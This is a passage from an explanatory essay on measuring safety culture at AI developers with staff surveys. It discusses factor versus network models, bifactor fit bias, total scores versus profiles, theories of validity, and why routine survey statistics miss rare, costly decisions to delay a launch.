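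Adding topics makes some accounts easier to test. Suppose the strict chain continues to willingness to delay, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. The partial correlation between leadership and willingness to delay, controlling for psychological safety and deference, is then zero. If all four topics instead reflected one factor and correlated at 0.64, it would be 0.28. With four-item subscores, random error changes these figures to about 0.05 and 0.25, and 250 respondents would usually be enough to tell them apart.

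*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) proposes a test based on such differences and argues that two models can be mathematically equivalent without being equally plausible. For example, a network can match a single-factor model of 16 items, but only if the strengths of its 120 links all follow from 16 loadings. Practices that influence one another would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern by chance. A good fit for one factor across many items is therefore some evidence for a common cause, though that cause could be loyalty to the company or fear of reprisal.

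Selection can also produce the same correlations. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) proved that, for yes-or-no answers, three kinds of model can be mathematically identical: one in which the answers share a common cause, one in which they influence each other, and one in which unrelated answers become correlated because of which cases enter the data. Selection could have this effect in a staff survey if mainly enthusiasts and critics respond.

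### What experiments and repeated surveys could show

Van Bork and colleagues recommend supplementing model fit with theory and, preferably, experiments. In the three-topic example, the accounts predict different results if a company raises one topic by one standard deviation without directly changing the others.

| Account | Effect of raising psychological safety | Effect of raising leadership commitment |
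|---|---|---|
| Common cause | None on leadership or deference | None on psychological safety or deference |
| Chain | Deference +0.33, leadership unchanged | Psychological safety +0.5, deference +0.5 |
| Network | Leadership +0.25, deference +0.25 | Psychological safety +0.25, deference +0.25 |

The composite account makes no prediction here. It defines the total and is compatible with any causal relation among the ingredients.

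A developer could randomly choose half its teams for training in how managers should respond to bad news. With teams of 10 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, it would need about 600 respondents in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.25 in scores on another topic. Detecting a rise of 0.5 would take about 150 in each half. But few interventions raise psychological safety by a full standard deviation, and detecting the effects of smaller increases would take far more people.

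Changing only one topic is also difficult. Staff may see the training as proof that leaders care about safety, and ratings of leaders would then rise even without a network. Comparing training that executives announce with training that an outside body offers might show how large this effect is.

Repeated surveys are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. If January's ratings of leaders predicted later changes in psychological safety, but January's psychological safety did not predict later changes in ratings of leaders, a chain would be more plausible than a network. However, a common cause could produce the same result if it affected opinions of leaders before it affected psychological safety. Kistermann and colleagues stress that studying how an individual changes requires many measurements of the same person. An AI developer would therefore need short, frequent surveys and a way to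 link each person's answers, and the linking may worry the staff who most need anonymity.

An outside event can help test for a common cause. If the chief executive's priorities were that cause, ratings on all topics should change roughly in proportion to their loadings when a new chief executive arrives. Similarly, if one cause explains the link between the survey and, say, reported incidents, topics with higher loadings should correlate more strongly with incidents. Questioning attitude seems not to have fit this pattern in the American nuclear survey. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that data will often violate the predictions of both reflective and formative models, so a developer may find that neither describes its survey well.

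### Why a general factor is easy to find

If all the items in a survey correlate positively, factor analysis will find a general factor at some level. Van Bork and colleagues explain that the factors will themselves correlate positively, so an analyst can factor-analyse them in turn until only one remains. Reporting a general factor therefore adds little to the observation that people who are positive about one topic tend to be positive about others. The factor's strength, measured for example by its share of the common variance, is more informative.

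Model comparisons often favour the bifactor model even when it is wrong, so they do not solve the problem. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (Greene, Eaton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 56 studies of mental disorders that compared a bifactor model with a correlated-factors model. The bifactor model fitted better in 95% of them.

To test whether better fit meant that the bifactor model was correct, they simulated data from three correlated factors and fitted both models to samples of 500 to 40,000 people. Some versions of the data included a small complication that neither model allowed for, such as an item that reflected two factors. When the data were continuous and included such a complication, the bifactor model did better on the RMSEA, CFI, TLI (an index similar to the CFI) and SRMR in about two thirds of comparisons and tied with the correct three-factor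 model in the rest.

The bifactor model can fit such complications in more ways. Suppose one item on psychological safety and one on delay both mention safety evaluations, so they correlate slightly more than their topics explain. The correlated-factors model has no loading to represent the extra correlation. The bifactor model can raise both items' loadings on the general factor and then adjust their topic loadings. The resulting improvement in fit comes from the shared phrase, not from a general opinion of safety.

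Some results that look like bias arise because the correlated-factors model in Greene and colleagues' simulation was a special case of the bifactor model. Without added complications, the bifactor model therefore reproduced the simulated correlations exactly, so ties in fit were to be expected and the simpler model was the sensible choice. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) usually selected the simpler model because it penalises extra parameters heavily. For the 16-item survey with 250 respondents, the bifactor model's 10 extra parameters would have to reduce chi-square by more than 10 × ln(250), or about 55, to give it the better BIC.

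The BIC was much better than the other indices, but not reliable. It favoured the bifactor model when the errors of two items on different factors correlated at 0.5. Greene and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which the BIC performed well with 800 people but not with 200, and the smaller sample is closer to the size of many AI developers' surveys.

Extra parameters may not be the only reason for the bifactor model's good fit. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues fitted three bifactor models to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 items. All three estimated 48 parameters and differed only in how they grouped the items.

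| Topic factors | Pairs of items that share a topic factor | Random matrices that met the fit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 of 120 | 41.7% |
| 4, as in the 16-item survey | 24 of 120 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 18 of 120 | 29.6% |

Models with fewer, larger groups fitted more often because their topic factors could account for more pairs of items. Bader and Moshagen had fitted common factor models to three million matrices and concluded that the number of parameters explained nearly all such differences in fit. If so, indices that adjust for that number, such as the RMSEA, would allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the earlier comparisons did not hold the number of parameters constant.

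The threshold in their own study was arbitrary, and the random matrices included many negative correlations that a safety survey would rarely produce. The percentages therefore don't show how often a developer would be misled. Greene and colleagues' simulation is more relevant because it used realistic loadings and small, plausible complications. It gives a developer good reason not to rely on a bifactor model's better fit alone, and to check whether its loadings make sense and recur in a second sample. *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (Waldman et al., 2023) also compares how reliably each model measures its factors.

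### The dispute over a total score

The Construction Safety Research Alliance, a partnership with the University of Colorado Boulder, rejects the use of a single number for safety culture. Its guide *Safety Culture Measurement, Metrics, and Benchmarking* describes companies that add up counts of safety policies, leaders' safety visits and training records and call the total safety culture. The guide calls this "a fallacy of logic" and recommends a patchwork of measures, each suited to what it measures. A one-page graphic, *Measuring Safety Culture is like measuring a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs*, likewise recommends measuring the ingredients without blending them.

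The objection is strongest when the ingredients have no common unit, as with training sessions and managers who listen. Edwards raises the related problem that adding up three separate ratings gives a result as ambiguous as a single answer about three things. Survey designers avoid questions that ask for such an answer because nobody can tell what it refers to.

Topics with equal weight in a total score may not have equal influence on it. Suppose a company adds up scores on four topics, each pair of which correlates at 0.5. Three have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the fourth, willingness to delay, has one of 1.5 because staff disagree sharply about it. Willingness to delay then accounts for 56% of the variance in the total, despite having a quarter of the weight.

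But it is sometimes valid to add up different things. *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs* (Law, Wong and Mobley, 1998) distinguishes constructs that lie behind their dimensions, constructs calculated from their dimensions, and constructs that consist of particular profiles. A calculated total can be a legitimate policy choice if the people who create it publish and defend the weights. It becomes misleading when they present it as measuring something that exists independently of the weights.

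The Colorado argument is also weaker against a total score from one staff survey. The alliance itself recommends validated safety climate surveys for measuring workers' perceptions, and survey items rated on the same agreement scale are easier to combine than policies and training records.

A strong general factor is a good statistical reason to use a survey's total score, which contains less random error than a subscore. The gap between two subscores is even less reliable than the subscores themselves. With factor correlations of 0.8, its reliability is (0.794 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.44. More than half of the variation among people in the gap between leadership and delay, for example, is therefore random error, so a team leader who interprets each person's profile will mostly be interpreting noise.

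Company averages are more precise than individual scores because random error largely cancels out across people. With 250 respondents, the average gap between leadership and delay scores has a standard error of only about 0.05 standard deviations, so a developer can measure its weak spots precisely.

The best argument for reporting a profile rather than a total is that strength on one topic may not make up for weakness on another. Generous funding for evaluations does little good if executives release the model whatever the evaluations find. A company could raise its total score by spending more on evaluations while becoming less willing to act on them. A regulator should therefore ask for the average on every topic, however many factors there are.

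### Whether validity requires a real attribute

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes the reading. On this view, correlations with other measures may help to show that a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

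A survey at one company has trouble meeting this standard because all staff work under the same top management and company-wide practices, which cannot explain why one employee's ratings are higher than another's. The survey's factors describe differences in what employees have experienced, what they have noticed or what they are willing to say. Those perceptions may well exist and cause the answers, so the survey could be a valid measure of perceived psychological safety. To show that it measures the company's safety culture, researchers would need evidence that differences between companies, or changes within one, affect the answers.

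The composite account fails the standard more directly, because it treats safety culture as only a sum that someone has chosen to calculate, and a sum cannot cause the answers that go into it. A network has real parts that influence one another, but no single attribute causes all the answers, so a total score would not measure one.

The opposing view, which the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* support, is that people validate particular interpretations and uses of scores. According to *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, the current definition of validity gives both a central place, but researchers have concentrated on the uses test developers intend. On this view, a regulator could reasonably use a survey to choose which AI developers to inspect if it found more serious problems at those with low scores. It would not first have to settle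 whether safety culture exists as a single attribute.

Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what scores mean and whether a use of them is justified. Separating the two helps here because a confidential survey might measure psychological safety well, yet the company could still use the scores badly. If it later tied managers' bonuses to them, for example, managers could press staff for high ratings.

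The causal standard seems right when a developer claims its safety culture has improved, because that claim is about more than the survey answers. It is too strict when the survey only helps managers decide which teams to visit.

### What internal structure offers without data on catastrophes

No developer can check its survey against a set of AI catastrophes, and waiting for enough of them to calculate a correlation would defeat the purpose. Internal structure is more readily available, and it can settle some questions:

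- It can refute a claimed structure. If a company says that it measures four distinct strengths and the four factors correlate at 0.98, its items do not distinguish them. If leadership and delay correlate at 0.3, a single score conceals an important difference.
- It can expose bad items. Beus and colleagues (2019) criticise safety climate surveys for asking how risky people's jobs are, which says little about whether the climate is good. An item such as "My team works on dangerous capabilities" could have the same flaw, and a low loading might reveal it.
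- It can show whether separate scores for individuals are precise and distinct enough to report.

None of these results shows that a factor represents safety culture, since even Maul's items with no text formed a factor. The results also do not show that the level of safety culture is adequate, because correlations do not depend on average ratings, and nobody knows what average rating would indicate that an AI developer is safe enough. Nor do they show that a high score prevents harm, because the nuclear survey's correlations involved complaints and emergency shutdowns rather than meltdowns.

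In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain why good scores on every part might not be enough. They describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact, and note that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together and act on it.

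Statistics from ordinary periods are also limited because they don't cover rare decisions. Suppose two AI companies have each postponed 20 routine launches by three days to finish safety checks. Staff at both see leaders fund the checks and approve the delays, so ratings of leadership commitment and of willingness to delay launches correlate at 0.95. An analyst might reasonably call the delay items redundant and remove them.

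Then an evaluation finds a serious problem a week before a competitor's release, and fixing it would take three months. One company stops and the other launches anyway. The 20 earlier launches could not have revealed this difference, because stopping would not have set either company back much in any of them.

A rare kind of decision may also have little effect on the overall statistics. Suppose that in one launch in 50, the outcome depends entirely on the part of willingness to delay that leadership commitment does not predict, and that this part has no effect in the other 49. If outcomes have the same mean and variance in both kinds of launch, the overall correlation between that part and outcomes is only 1/50, or 0.02. A study would need almost 20,000 launches for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation, even if the one launch in 50 carried nearly all the risk of serious harm.

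The delay items are worth keeping only if they cover delays that would be expensive for the company. "This company's leaders would postpone a launch by three months if a competitor were about to release" is better than an item about routine delays. Even then, most staff would be guessing about a situation they had never seen. A rehearsal in which executives face a failed evaluation just before a launch could give staff something to judge by, though stopping an imaginary release is easier than stopping a real one.
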